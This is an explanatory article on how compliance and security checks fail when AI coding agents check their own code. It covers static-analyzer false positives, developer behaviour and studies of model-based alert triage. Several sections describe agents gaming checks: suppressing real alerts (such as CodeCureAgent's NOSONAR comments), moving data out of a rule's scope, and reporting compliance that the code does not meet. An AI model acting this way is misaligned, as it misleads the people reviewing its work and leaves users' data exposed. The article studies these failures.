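# How compliance and safety checks fail when AI coding agents run them on their own code

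## How a coding agent checks its own code for compliance

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, such as building a page where customers can upload documents, and the agent writes the code. That code usually has to comply with data-protection law, security standards and the project's own conventions, and agents now help show that it does. After writing the code, the agent runs a checker, which is any tool or model that judges whether code meets a rule. It then changes what the checker flags and reports the outcome to the developer.

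### Security problems in agent-written code

People rely on automatic checks largely because agents write so much code. In the real users' sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents wrote more than half of the code that users committed (saved to a project's history). In 41% of cases, they wrote more than 99% of it. The agents seldom signalled uncertainty, and users typically caught errors only when they looked for them.

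Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, searched for security problems in 4,022 pull requests from agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Devin. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that someone must accept before it enters the project. The study covered only files where a mistake is dangerous, such as build configuration and shell scripts. Two language models flagged at least one "security smell", a pattern that suggests risk without proving a flaw, in 38.9% of the pull requests. Because the study selected risky files, this figure is not an estimate for agent code in general. Most smells (82.3%) concerned the software supply chain. Typically, the code fetched an outside component without specifying its exact version, so a tampered release could enter later. Nearly all the critical findings were passwords or keys written directly into the code.

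Sakib and colleagues traced 67.6% of the 74 genuine leaked secrets to the people working alongside the agents, rather than to the agents themselves. Human reviewers and security bots together missed 60 of the 74 before the code entered the project.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) identified 675 security-related submissions among more than 33,000 agent pull requests. It repeatedly found injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command, and path traversal, where a crafted file name reaches files outside the intended folder.

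It is harder to tell whether agents do worse than people. *SWE-chat* reports that commits written almost wholly by agents had about 3.8 times the human-only rate of vulnerabilities, but the count comes from an automatic scanner and may include false alarms. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.5% of agent pull requests that drew no discussion left the project's number of vulnerabilities unchanged. Both results can be true, since many changes may not affect security, and an unchanged total can hide edits that fix one flaw and add another. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. The scanner reported new quality issues in 190 of them and no outright vulnerabilities, though it marked 83 places as security-sensitive, most often because of encryption. The study did not compare these with human-written fixes.

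Agents produce code faster than people can read it. A scanner can run on every change, but it can still miss problems, as the automated bots did with those secrets.

### The loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the general pattern for the company's own agent: gather context, take action, verify results, and repeat until the task is complete. The model decides at each point what to do next. For compliance, the pattern comes to this:

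1. The agent receives a task, along with any written rules the project keeps for agents.
2. It writes the code.
3. It runs a checker on the code, or reviews the code itself.
4. It edits the code in response to the findings, and may check again.
5. It reports that the code complies, often in a summary attached to the pull request.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, built such a loop into its Copilot agent in October 2025. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), Copilot runs CodeQL on its new code. CodeQL is a static analyzer, a program that inspects source code for rule violations without running it. When a checker reports that a line of code breaks a rule, the report is called an alert. Copilot also compares newly added outside components with a database of known vulnerabilities, scans for passwords and keys, and gets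 an automatic code review. It tries to fix any problems these checks find, then finishes the pull request and summarises what it did.

GitHub extended these checks to agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that the checks have stopped "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since their launch, but does not report how many they missed or wrongly flagged. A month later, GitHub introduced a version that starts from an existing alert. A developer assigns the alert to Copilot, which explores the code, drafts a fix and reruns the original analysis to check whether the alert closes. If it does not, Copilot tries again. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) reports that generating a fix usually takes two to four minutes.

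A person still decides whether to merge the agent's code. GitHub does not let Copilot approve or merge its own pull requests, and the developer who requested a pull request cannot approve it either. The reviewer can read a log of the session. But administrators can turn the checks off, and the agent writes the explanation of the fix that comes with the pull request.

### From a legal duty to a verdict

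Legal duties are rarely written in a form that a tool like CodeQL can test. Article 32 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations that handle personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must weigh the state of the art, the cost, and the harm that a breach could do to people. The article gives encryption as one example of a suitable measure, to be used only "as appropriate". *What's required under the UK GDPR*, guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, notes that the law's security principle does not define "appropriate".

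A requirement is what a law, standard or project rule exists to achieve, such as keeping personal data secure. An organisation meets it by adopting a control, which is a concrete measure such as encrypting stored files. Somebody has to translate requirements into controls, and *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes the work of turning regulations into demands on software as still largely manual and prone to error. The GDPR alone has 99 articles, and engineers have no systematic way to tell which clauses apply to software. They can't simply hand the job to a language model either, because *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025), a set of test cases for this skill, describes models' ability to connect articles of law with flaws in code as largely unexamined.

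The control then becomes a rule that a machine can test. Suppose the upload page stores its documents in an Amazon S3 bucket, a container for files. AWS's ready-made rule *s3-bucket-server-side-encryption-enabled* passes the bucket if default encryption is on or if the bucket's policy denies unencrypted uploads. Otherwise it marks the bucket NON_COMPLIANT. An agent that receives this result adds the missing setting to the configuration, runs the rule again and reports that the storage complies, even though the original duty was to weigh risks to people and the rule checked only how encryption was configured.

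A compliance check can fail in four ways. The rule can fail to capture the requirement, the checker can make a mistake, the agent can misinterpret the result, and the agent can change the code or the report to satisfy the rule without meeting the requirement.

### The rule misses the requirement

For example, AWS now encrypts new files in S3 by default, so passing the encryption rule is almost no evidence that a project was built with care. S3 also decrypts files automatically for anyone with permission to read them, so a bucket that a developer has mistakenly made public can pass the rule while exposing every customer's documents.

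Sometimes a check is looser than the requirement it is meant to test. AWS's *Change log for Security Hub CSPM controls* records that in May 2025 AWS removed a password check from its tests for PCI DSS 4.0.1, a payment-card security standard. The check accepted seven-character passwords, but the standard required eight. Until November of that year, another check, meant to catch networks that automatically hand out public internet addresses, looked only at the older address format, IPv4, so a network that handed out public addresses in the newer format, IPv6, would have passed.

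Even a mathematical proof does not catch mistakes that the specification fails to rule out. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software together with formal specifications, and a theorem prover confirmed that the code met them, discharging 49,280 proof obligations. One agent, working on the SSH protocol for secure remote connections, swapped two fields in the step that derives encryption keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the property that the swap violated. Only a test independent of the prover exposed the mistake. When the code connected to OpenSSH, an existing implementation of the protocol, the opening handshake succeeded but the first encrypted packet failed. Simpler checkers have such gaps too. In a trial of generated code against SOC 2, a security standard for service companies, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026)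 reports real vulnerabilities that a first checklist scored as clean.

### The checker errs

A checker can also misapply its own rule, either by flagging code that has no real problem (a false positive) or by missing a real problem. Two measures describe how often this happens: precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems, and recall, the share of real problems that the checker flags.

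Suppose a project has 1,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and 20 of them are flawed. A checker with 80% recall flags 16 of the flawed functions and misses 4. If it also flags 5% of the 980 sound functions, it raises 49 false alarms. The agent then receives 65 alerts, 16 of them true, so precision is 16/65, or about 25%.

Three alerts in four are wrong, although the checker errs on only one sound function in twenty. The cause is the rarity of flaws. Write *b* for the share of functions with flaws, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of sound functions that the checker flags; then

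precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 200 of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same checker would produce 160 true alerts and 40 false ones, a precision of 80%. A checker can therefore have high precision on a test set with many flawed samples but lower precision on ordinary code, where flaws are rarer.

Sakib and colleagues found a result close to the 25% case. Measured against human labels on 376 file changes, their pair of models identified security smells with a precision of 0.908 and a recall of 0.775, but only 74 of 272 labelled secrets (27.2%) were genuine, live credentials. The models were good at recognising text that looks like a password, but it is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether the password works. Part of this shortfall is therefore due to the rule rather than the checker.

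Precision is also easier to measure than recall. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to convert written project instructions into 788 automatic checks for 12 open-source projects. The checks raised 5,435 alerts on the existing code. Human annotators judged a random sample of 384 alerts and found about 17% wrong, which gives a precision of roughly 83%. Recall is unknown because nobody had a list of the violations the checks missed.

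### The agent misjudges the verdict

An agent with 65 alerts has to triage them, which means deciding which are real and need a fix. It can wrongly dismiss one of the 16 true alerts, or act on one of the 49 false ones and rework sound code. It can also misjudge the functions that draw no alert. In the same example, 4 of those 935 functions are flawed, so an agent that reports them all as safe claims more than the check supports.

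How much judgement the agent needs depends partly on how strict the checks are. Sharma's system deliberately reads ambiguous instructions in the strictest way. For example, it turns "Use pnpm", an instruction to use one package installer, into a ban on three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant a single folder. Sharma argues that the resulting false alarms are acceptable because developers can override them, whereas missed violations go unnoticed and accumulate. In Sharma's view, an agent that meets a badly scoped rule can propose better wording for the instruction. This assumes that the agent can tell a badly scoped rule from one that is merely inconvenient, an ability that Sharma's experiments did not measure.

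### The agent changes the code or the report to suit the rule

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, argued that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Similarly, the number of open alerts may track a project's security tolerably well while nobody is trying to lower it. Once an agent has to bring that number to zero, the link weakens, because some ways of reaching zero leave the code no safer.

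AI researchers call behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective but misses its purpose "specification gaming". It requires no intent to deceive. An agent told to clear an encryption alert might move customers' documents to a storage service that the rule does not cover. Or it might add a suppression, which is a comment or setting that stops the analyzer from reporting the alert. Either change improves the check's result but leaves the documents as exposed as before.

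GitHub's alert-fixing loop treats a fix as successful when the alert closes. But an alert can also close because the feature containing the flaw was removed, and the human reviewer has to notice when that happens.

An agent's compliance score can also be inflated without any gaming. Sharma gave a coding agent 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, under three conditions. The share of final patches free of violations was 88.3% when automatic checks reported violations back to the agent, 67.0% when it had only the written instructions, and 50.3% when a second language model criticised its patches. But the checks that gave the feedback in the first condition also scored the patches, so the agent had already seen results from the checks that would score it. The benchmark's own tests, which are independent of those checks, showed a much smaller gain. The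 agent solved 57.3% of tasks with feedback from the checks, 53.0% with instructions alone and 52.3% with the critic. The critic's 50.3% may also be unreliable, because the paper prints the same count, 151 clean patches out of 300, for the checks' verdict on those patches and for the critic's own.

An agent's compliance report can be wrong even when the code has not changed. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents can produce verified software but can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". *ProdPilot* (2026), a system that prepares agent-written projects for release, assumes that models cannot judge their own code, so it accepts a fix based on the rule's checker rather than the agent's report of success. This guards against false reports but not against rules that fail to capture their requirements, and an edit that satisfies only the checker could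 still pass. The design in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* goes further and trusts no agent or solver by default, but its weaker point is the integrity of the specifications and the tools that enforce them.

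## Why developers ignore static-analysis warnings

Human developers ran static analyzers before agents did, and they did not act on many of the alerts, which they usually call warnings. Most studies of the problem report a "false positive rate", which is the share of alerts that are wrong (one minus precision). The checker in the earlier example would have a rate of about 75%.

### What developers complain about

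Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, of whom 16 worked at a large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. They asked about past use of analyzers, watched most participants run one, and asked them to suggest designs for a better tool. All 20 thought such tools worthwhile, but 14 complained about the output, including false positives and the number of warnings, and 17 said the tools were hard to configure. Nineteen said the warnings did not explain enough for them to work out what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Some thought false alarms would bother them less if the tools presented results better. The sample is small, and everyone in it had already used an analyzer, so the study provides no evidence about developers who never tried one.

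*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 replied. Their biggest complaint about analyzers was unwanted rules that are on by default, followed by bad warning messages and then false positives. Missed problems ranked near the bottom. Among 13 kinds of problem an analyzer could look for, respondents ranked security first and compliance tenth.

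Respondents also gave the highest false positive rate they would tolerate. A rate of 5% was acceptable to 90% of them, 15% to 47%, and 20% to 24%. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to stay below 15–20%, but by these figures more than half of respondents would reject even 15%. Respondents' stated limits may differ from their behavior, though. Only 9% had used an analyzer and then stopped, mainly because their team's policy changed, they lacked a suitable tool, or they moved to a team or company that did not use an analyzer.

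When the same developers had to choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false alarms even if that meant missing real issues, and 50.7% wanted fewer missed issues even if that meant more false alarms. A later literature survey, *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), describes Microsoft's developers as willing to miss some flaws in exchange for much less noise, but this is true of only about half of them.

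False positives are still the most common complaint about static analysis in the literature. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) found that over two-thirds of the papers it reviewed mentioned them, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next complaint, poor output. These are counts of papers rather than developers, and some of the papers may rest on the same few studies.

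### How false alarms hide true ones

Developers may ignore correct warnings from a static analyzer when too many of its other warnings are false. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem from the experience of the developers at Coverity, a company that began selling a static analyzer in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. When more than about 30% of warnings are false, people start to ignore the tool, and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Because they trust the tool less, they dismiss complicated but correct warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for a false-alarm rate below 20% in its established checks, and usually preferred reducing false alarms to finding more bugs.

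A little arithmetic shows why skipping every alert can be a reasonable decision. Developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm, according to Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. At 15 minutes each, the 65 alerts in the earlier example would take about 16 hours, 12 of them spent on false alarms. Let *p* be the reader's estimate of the chance that an alert is real, *c* the cost of checking it, and *L* the loss that the reader prevents by catching a real flaw. Checking is worthwhile only if

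*pL* > *c*.

Each false alarm lowers the reader's estimate of *p*. The reader cannot tell true alerts from false ones without checking them, so once that estimate falls below *c*/*L*, it makes sense to skip them all, including the 16 real ones. A reader who stops checking also gets no evidence that the estimate was too low.

Developers can lose trust in a checker even when it is right. Bessey and colleagues recall a programmer who wrongly insisted that the C language standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Users commonly labelled alerts they did not understand as false, so their company, Coverity, abandoned some analyses whose results were hard to explain. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because they were hard to explain to users, though not especially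 difficult to find. People also tended to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three alerts were false.

Managers had their own reasons to dislike new alerts. One Coverity customer had fixed about half of 2,400 reported errors, then upgraded to a better version of the analyzer, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. Some companies chose never to upgrade, which guaranteed that their error count would appear to improve. This is an example of Goodhart's law that predates AI coding agents.

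This evidence comes from commercial experience rather than an experiment, and Bessey and colleagues caution against drawing lessons from a single case, so the 30% figure is best read as a rule of thumb. Noise is also only part of the explanation, because even correct alerts can crowd each other out. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where an important signal can disappear among minor ones. According to one interview study summarised in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, developers engaged much more with security alerts when their project had its own security specialists.

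### Effective false positives

Engineers at Google began to judge analyzers by whether developers act on the alerts. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian et al., 2018) calls an alert an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. Unlike a false positive in the technical sense, which depends only on the code, an effective false positive also depends on the reader.

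Google gives the example of one of its analyses, which flags calls to the "contains" method of Java hash tables. A hash table stores values under keys, and developers often call "contains" to look for a key, although it looks for a value. If the developer did mean to look for a value, the alert is technically false. But it is not an effective false positive if the developer responds by replacing the call with "containsValue", which does the same thing and makes the code clearer. Conversely, an alert about a real fault is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing.

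The two rates can differ widely. Suppose an analyzer raises 100 alerts, of which 90 are real. Developers ignore 30 of the real ones because the messages confuse them, and act on 4 of the 10 false ones because the suggested change tidies the code. The technical false positive rate is 10%, but the effective rate is 36%, because developers took no action on 30 real alerts and 6 false ones.

Google requires that a check that stops code from compiling produce no effective false positives. A check that comments during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it enters the codebase, must keep its effective false-positive rate below 10%, a limit that Sadowski and colleagues admit was somewhat arbitrary at first. Reviewers and authors can click "Not useful" on an alert, which sends a bug report to the team that owns the analyzer. If the proportion of these clicks gets too high, Google disables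 the analyzer until its owners improve it.

This feedback improved one check that warned developers when they passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week someone complained that the alert was wrong. It was right every time, so a more accurate analysis would not have helped. The function recognised only one kind of placeholder, and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the message to explain this.

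This measure counts only the people who click to object, so an alert that everyone silently ignores may not lower an analyzer's score. A check that correctly finds serious flaws but explains them badly can also score as poorly as one that is wrong, and its owners may find it easier to remove the check than to write a better explanation.

### When the alert arrives

Google tried three times to make FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java, part of its developers' routine, and failed each time. In 2006 it put the results on a dashboard that few people visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the tool's warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed only 640. Many of the warnings described actual bugs, but a good share of those bugs were not important enough to fix. The third attempt posted alerts during code review. Google ended it in 2011, partly because effective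 false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Facebook's developers fixed far more alerts when they saw them during code review. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019), the company first ran Infer, its analyzer for mobile and server code, every night over the whole Android codebase. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the alerts were false. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70% with the same analysis and the same false positive rate.

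Facebook's developers gave two reasons for ignoring alerts from the nightly run. The alerts interrupted their work and made them recall different code, whereas at code review they were already thinking about the code in question. A nightly alert might also reach the wrong person, since whoever wrote the faulty line might have left the company. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person who just caused the problem.

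Facebook changed more than the timing of its warnings. The nightly run covered old code as well as new, while the code-review version normally reported only problems that the current change introduced. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed developers at Google, respondents considered 74% of the issues flagged at compile time to be "real problems", compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Testing and review had probably already caught the most important errors in the older code. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from more important alerts rather than better timing. Google's failed third attempt also suggests that good timing is not enough if developers distrust the analyzer.

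### What happens to suppressed warnings

Developers can suppress an alert they have decided is not worth fixing, and 46% of the Microsoft respondents said they did. Some of the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted to suppress warnings temporarily. One was afraid to turn a warning off in case he forgot to turn it back on. Another wanted to record the conditions under which a harmless warning would become a problem.

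Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, searched 46 popular open-source Python projects for comments that silence Pylint, a common Python analyzer. They found 7,357 suppressions in about 6.7 million lines of code, or roughly one for every six files. One project had 3,200 and 14 had none. The count understates how much developers silence because it leaves out warnings that projects turn off in configuration files, as 26 of the 46 did. Most of the suppressions concerned matters such as naming conventions and overly broad error handling, and only 39 concerned security vulnerabilities.

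To learn why developers suppress warnings, Hu and colleagues read project histories, wrote to developers, and collected explanations from undergraduates working on Java and JavaScript projects. Overall, 34.4% of the reasons were false positives, 26.8% were deliberate decisions to leave a correct warning alone, and 21.1% were poor configuration of the analyzer. But every configuration case came from the students' JavaScript projects. In the open-source Python projects, deliberate decisions account for 100 of 206 cases (49%) and false positives for 63 (31%). These developers often accepted that a warning was correct but did not think it mattered. For example, a developer might keep a function name that breaks the analyzer's convention because it matches the name in an outside library.

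Suppressions tend to accumulate. In ten Python projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. Often someone had fixed the underlying problem and forgotten to delete the comment. In 99 cases the suppression used a name that Pylint had since changed. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but not by default.

A forgotten suppression can also hide a later problem. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression began silencing additional warnings as the code changed, including 6 where the suppression had previously been useless. One comment at the top of a file originally covered 3 warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who wrote the code that triggered the new warnings had not added the suppression, and may never have known there was anything to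 check. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the hidden warnings pointed to real faults.

### When a noisy checker is worth it

The condition *pL* > *c* also explains why some organisations accept many false alarms. If only one alert in twenty is real and each takes 15 minutes to check, finding one flaw takes five hours on average. That is far too long to spend on an awkward variable name, but worthwhile for a flaw that would expose every customer's documents. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that the way they weigh costs and benefits may not suit fields such as aerospace and medical devices.

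Developers at Facebook fixed only about half of what its check for concurrency errors reported. By Google's definition, roughly half of the check's alerts were therefore effective false positives, five times the share Google allows in code review. But concurrency errors are hard to track down by other means, and the developers told Distefano and colleagues that they valued the reports. The check led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

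Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security and privacy flaws than for crashes, but it limits who has to deal with them. Its security analyzer, Zoncolan, shows all of its alerts to security engineers, who triage them. It comments directly on a developer's change only for kinds of flaw where its alerts are very reliable, and sends less certain ones to a security engineer on call. Distefano and colleagues report that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. They knew of about 11 flaws that it should have caught but missed, though this counts only flaws found by other means. Close to 80% of its reports led to action, so Zoncolan is better evidence for sending alerts to the right people than for tolerating very low precision.

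The five-hour calculation also depends on the person checking the twentieth alert as carefully as the first. Coverity's experience suggests most developers would become less careful. A very noisy checker probably needs people whose job is to check every alert.

### What carries over to an agent

A coding agent avoids several of these problems. It usually gets the alerts while it is still working on the code, so it doesn't face the interruptions and unfamiliar old code that made Facebook's nightly lists ineffective. It doesn't get bored, and if it starts each task afresh, it doesn't remember earlier false alarms. Du and colleagues put the cost of model-based methods at no more than 12 cents per alarm, and with *c* that low, it is worth checking almost everything.

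But the calculation assumes that whoever checks an alert reaches the right answer, and an agent may not. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which presents a system for repairing static-analysis alerts, gives an example from the analyzer SonarQube. The documentation for one rule includes instructions to delete private fields (pieces of data internal to one part of a program) that nothing uses. The alert was false, and deleting the field would break the program. An agent that followed the instructions would have broken working code that a developer who had stopped reading SonarQube's alerts would have left alone. This is overcompliance, which means following an alert even though doing so breaks what the task requires. Earlier repair tools assumed that every alert needed a fix. CodeCureAgent first decides whether the alert is real, then fixes the code or suppresses the alert, so a wrong decision can either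 break the code or hide a real flaw.

Agents could also weaken the feedback that Google relied on to improve its analyzers. When developers ignored or rejected alerts, a check's owners could learn that it was wrong, badly explained or unimportant. An agent that changes the code in response to every alert brings the effective false positive rate to zero, however many of those alerts are false.

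## Agents that sort true alarms from false ones

An agent that triaged alerts reliably would remove many of the false alarms that make developers stop reading alerts, and it would avoid changing sound code. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that language models can recognise most false alarms. Results vary much more on the share of real flaws the models also dismiss, which ranges from none to two-thirds.

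### The trial at Tencent

Du and colleagues collected 433 alerts that BkCheck, Tencent's own static analyzer, raised on the company's advertising software between September 2024 and June 2025. The alerts concerned three common bugs: dereferencing a null pointer, reading or writing outside an array, and dividing by zero. Tencent's reviewers had already judged each alert and found 328 (76%) to be false. The rate in daily work is probably higher, because the study excluded alerts whose code was incomplete or inaccessible. Du and colleagues put the rate above 90% when those alerts are included.

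A false alarm takes about 20 minutes to inspect, because a second person repeats the inspection whenever the first calls an alert false. At that rate, the 328 false alarms in the study would have taken roughly 109 hours, although the 20-minute figure comes from interviews with only five employees.

Du and colleagues then gave the alerts to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. They tried a plain prompt, three kinds of enriched prompt, and two hybrid methods that combine a model with static analysis. Each range below runs from the worst to the best of the four models on that measure.

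| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 24–40% | 76–94% |
| Prompt with descriptions of bug types | 52–65% | 54–87% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA (hybrid) | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA (hybrid) | 94–98% | 75–88% |

LLM4SA shows the model the alert together with hundreds of lines of surrounding code. LLM4PFA breaks the problem down further by using static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the error by the route the alert describes. The model then looks up whatever code it needs to decide whether those conditions can all hold at once. For example, if a division fails only when a count is zero, but an earlier line exits the function whenever the count is zero, the conditions contradict each other and the alert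 is false.

Even the best method dismisses some real bugs. With GPT-4o, LLM4PFA removed 98% of the false alarms but also dismissed about 26 of the 105 real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, it removed 94% of the false alarms and dismissed about 13 real bugs. Tencent expects a method to keep at least 90% of the real bugs, which no version of LLM4PFA did. Du and colleagues therefore suggest that the method could replace one of the two rounds of human review, but not both. The models' explanations also cut the time the remaining reviewers needed to check an alert from about ten minutes to three.

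Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide such losses. LineVul, an older detector in the same trial, was 76% accurate because it called every alert false, which meant it caught no bugs.

The alerts that no method sorted correctly tended to be in functions with about 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than average. Most of BkCheck's alerts involve only short stretches of code, so the results may be worse for analyzers that trace data across many files.

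Newer models can do better. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) gave ten models CodeQL alerts, each with the data's path through the program and a short guide to that kind of flaw. On alerts from seven real Java projects, GPT-5 recognised 32 of 35 false alarms and dismissed none of the 23 real flaws. But 29 of the false alarms came from two projects with no real flaws in the set, and 58 alerts are too few to show that the model never dismisses a real flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models on an artificial benchmark but recognised only 8 of the 35 false alarms, so a good benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's own code.

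### How a real alert gets silenced

The system in *CodeCureAgent* acts on its own verdict, whereas the model at Tencent only gave one. A first agent reads the rule's documentation, looks up where the program uses the flagged code, and decides whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything. A second agent then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning, usually by adding the comment NOSONAR to the flagged line.

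The system accepts a change only if the project still builds, SonarQube reports neither the original alert nor a new one, and the project's tests pass. Of 1,000 alerts from 106 Java projects, the agent classified 304 as false, and 968 of its changes passed all three checks.

The researchers inspected 291 of these cases by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the data. The agent was wrong about 5 of the 191 alerts it had called real and 19 of the 100 it had called false. It therefore dismissed 19 of the sample's 205 real alerts (9%) as false and set out to silence them.

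The three checks offer little protection against this mistake. If the agent treats a false alert as real and breaks working code, the build or a test may fail, and the agent has to try again. But suppressing a real alert removes it without changing the program's behavior, so the tests can't detect the mistake. All but one of the 304 suppressions passed.

*CodeCureAgent* presents this as the milder error, since a missed repair leaves the program no worse than before. That is reasonable for most of its data, because 87.7% of the alerts concerned code quality rather than bugs or security. It is less reassuring for a vulnerability, because the agent hides the open alert and the scan then comes back clean. The comment also silences every other alert on the same line, including any that later edits cause. The human suppressions that Hu and colleagues studied had the same effect.

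In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the model ignored information it already had. In nine more, the rule was imprecise or poorly documented, so better documentation might prevent some of these errors with the same model. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may make fewer mistakes. A single researcher did most of the manual inspection.

### Coding agents as filters

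*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well three general-purpose coding agents, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, sort true alarms from false ones, each running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or DeepSeek Chat. The main test was the OWASP Benchmark, which has 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them with a deliberately planted flaw. Four static analyzers together flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 sound programs, a false positive rate of 98.3%. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced that rate the most, to 6.3%.

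Xiong and Zhang then ran the same combination on the flawed programs. It completed 1,411 of them and dismissed 314 (22%) as false alarms.

Applied to the earlier project with 65 alerts, these rates would remove about 46 of the 49 false alarms and three or four of the 16 true ones. Precision would rise from 25% to about 80%, and developers would have far less to read. But the analyzer had already missed 4 of the 20 flawed functions, and the filter's misses come on top of those. If *r* is the analyzer's recall and *m* is the share of real alerts that the filter dismisses, then

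overall recall = *r*(1 − *m*).

Here that is 0.80 × 0.78, or about 62%. The filter can lower recall but cannot raise it, because it checks only the code that the analyzer flagged.

The agent's mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of flaw. It dismissed about 1% of SQL injections and 2% of command injections, where it could trace an attacker's input through the code to the point of harm. But it dismissed 77% of weak encryption cases, 85% of weak hashing cases (hashing scrambles data such as passwords so that the original is hard to recover), and half of the cases in which a cookie lacked the setting that keeps it off unencrypted connections. Code with these flaws runs normally, and there is often no hostile input to trace, so the agent has to know that an algorithm is too weak. Sometimes it treated the alert as mere best-practice advice or assumed a safeguard that did not exist.

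This pattern is a problem for compliance work, where encryption is one of the most common checks. An agent with a good average score on security alerts could still be wrong about most of the encryption alerts it receives.

Xiong and Zhang also tested the agents on 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, most of them labelled by one of the researchers. The kind of error an agent made depended largely on its model. GPT-5 in OpenHands recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate in this test, but the study's percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged. DeepSeek Chat in the same agent dismissed no real flaws but recognised only 12 of 31 false alarms.

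The most encouraging result came from 50 alerts on C and C++ code published after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ends. SWE-agent with that model recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of the 28 real problems. Given a single prompt, the same model recognised just 8 of the 22 false alarms, even when the prompt contained every file the agent had opened, so the agent's advantage came from searching step by step. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms claimed that a variable was unused, which an agent can refute by finding one place that uses it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well agents handle alerts that a simple search can't settle.

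### Why a dismissal needs more evidence

Dismissing an alert takes more evidence than confirming one, because a single run of the program that triggers the bug is enough to confirm it, while a reviewer has to rule out every such run to dismiss the alert. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a model's explanation, however plausible, cannot rule them all out.

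One example is an audio driver for Android phones. The driver takes a number from the user, rejects it if it exceeds 16, and then runs a loop that fills that many entries of a 16-entry array. Because the check comes just before the loop, the alert about writing outside the array looks false. But the number is a 64-bit integer and can be negative, so −(2³² − 17) passes the check. The driver then copies it into a 32-bit variable, which cuts off the upper half and leaves 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

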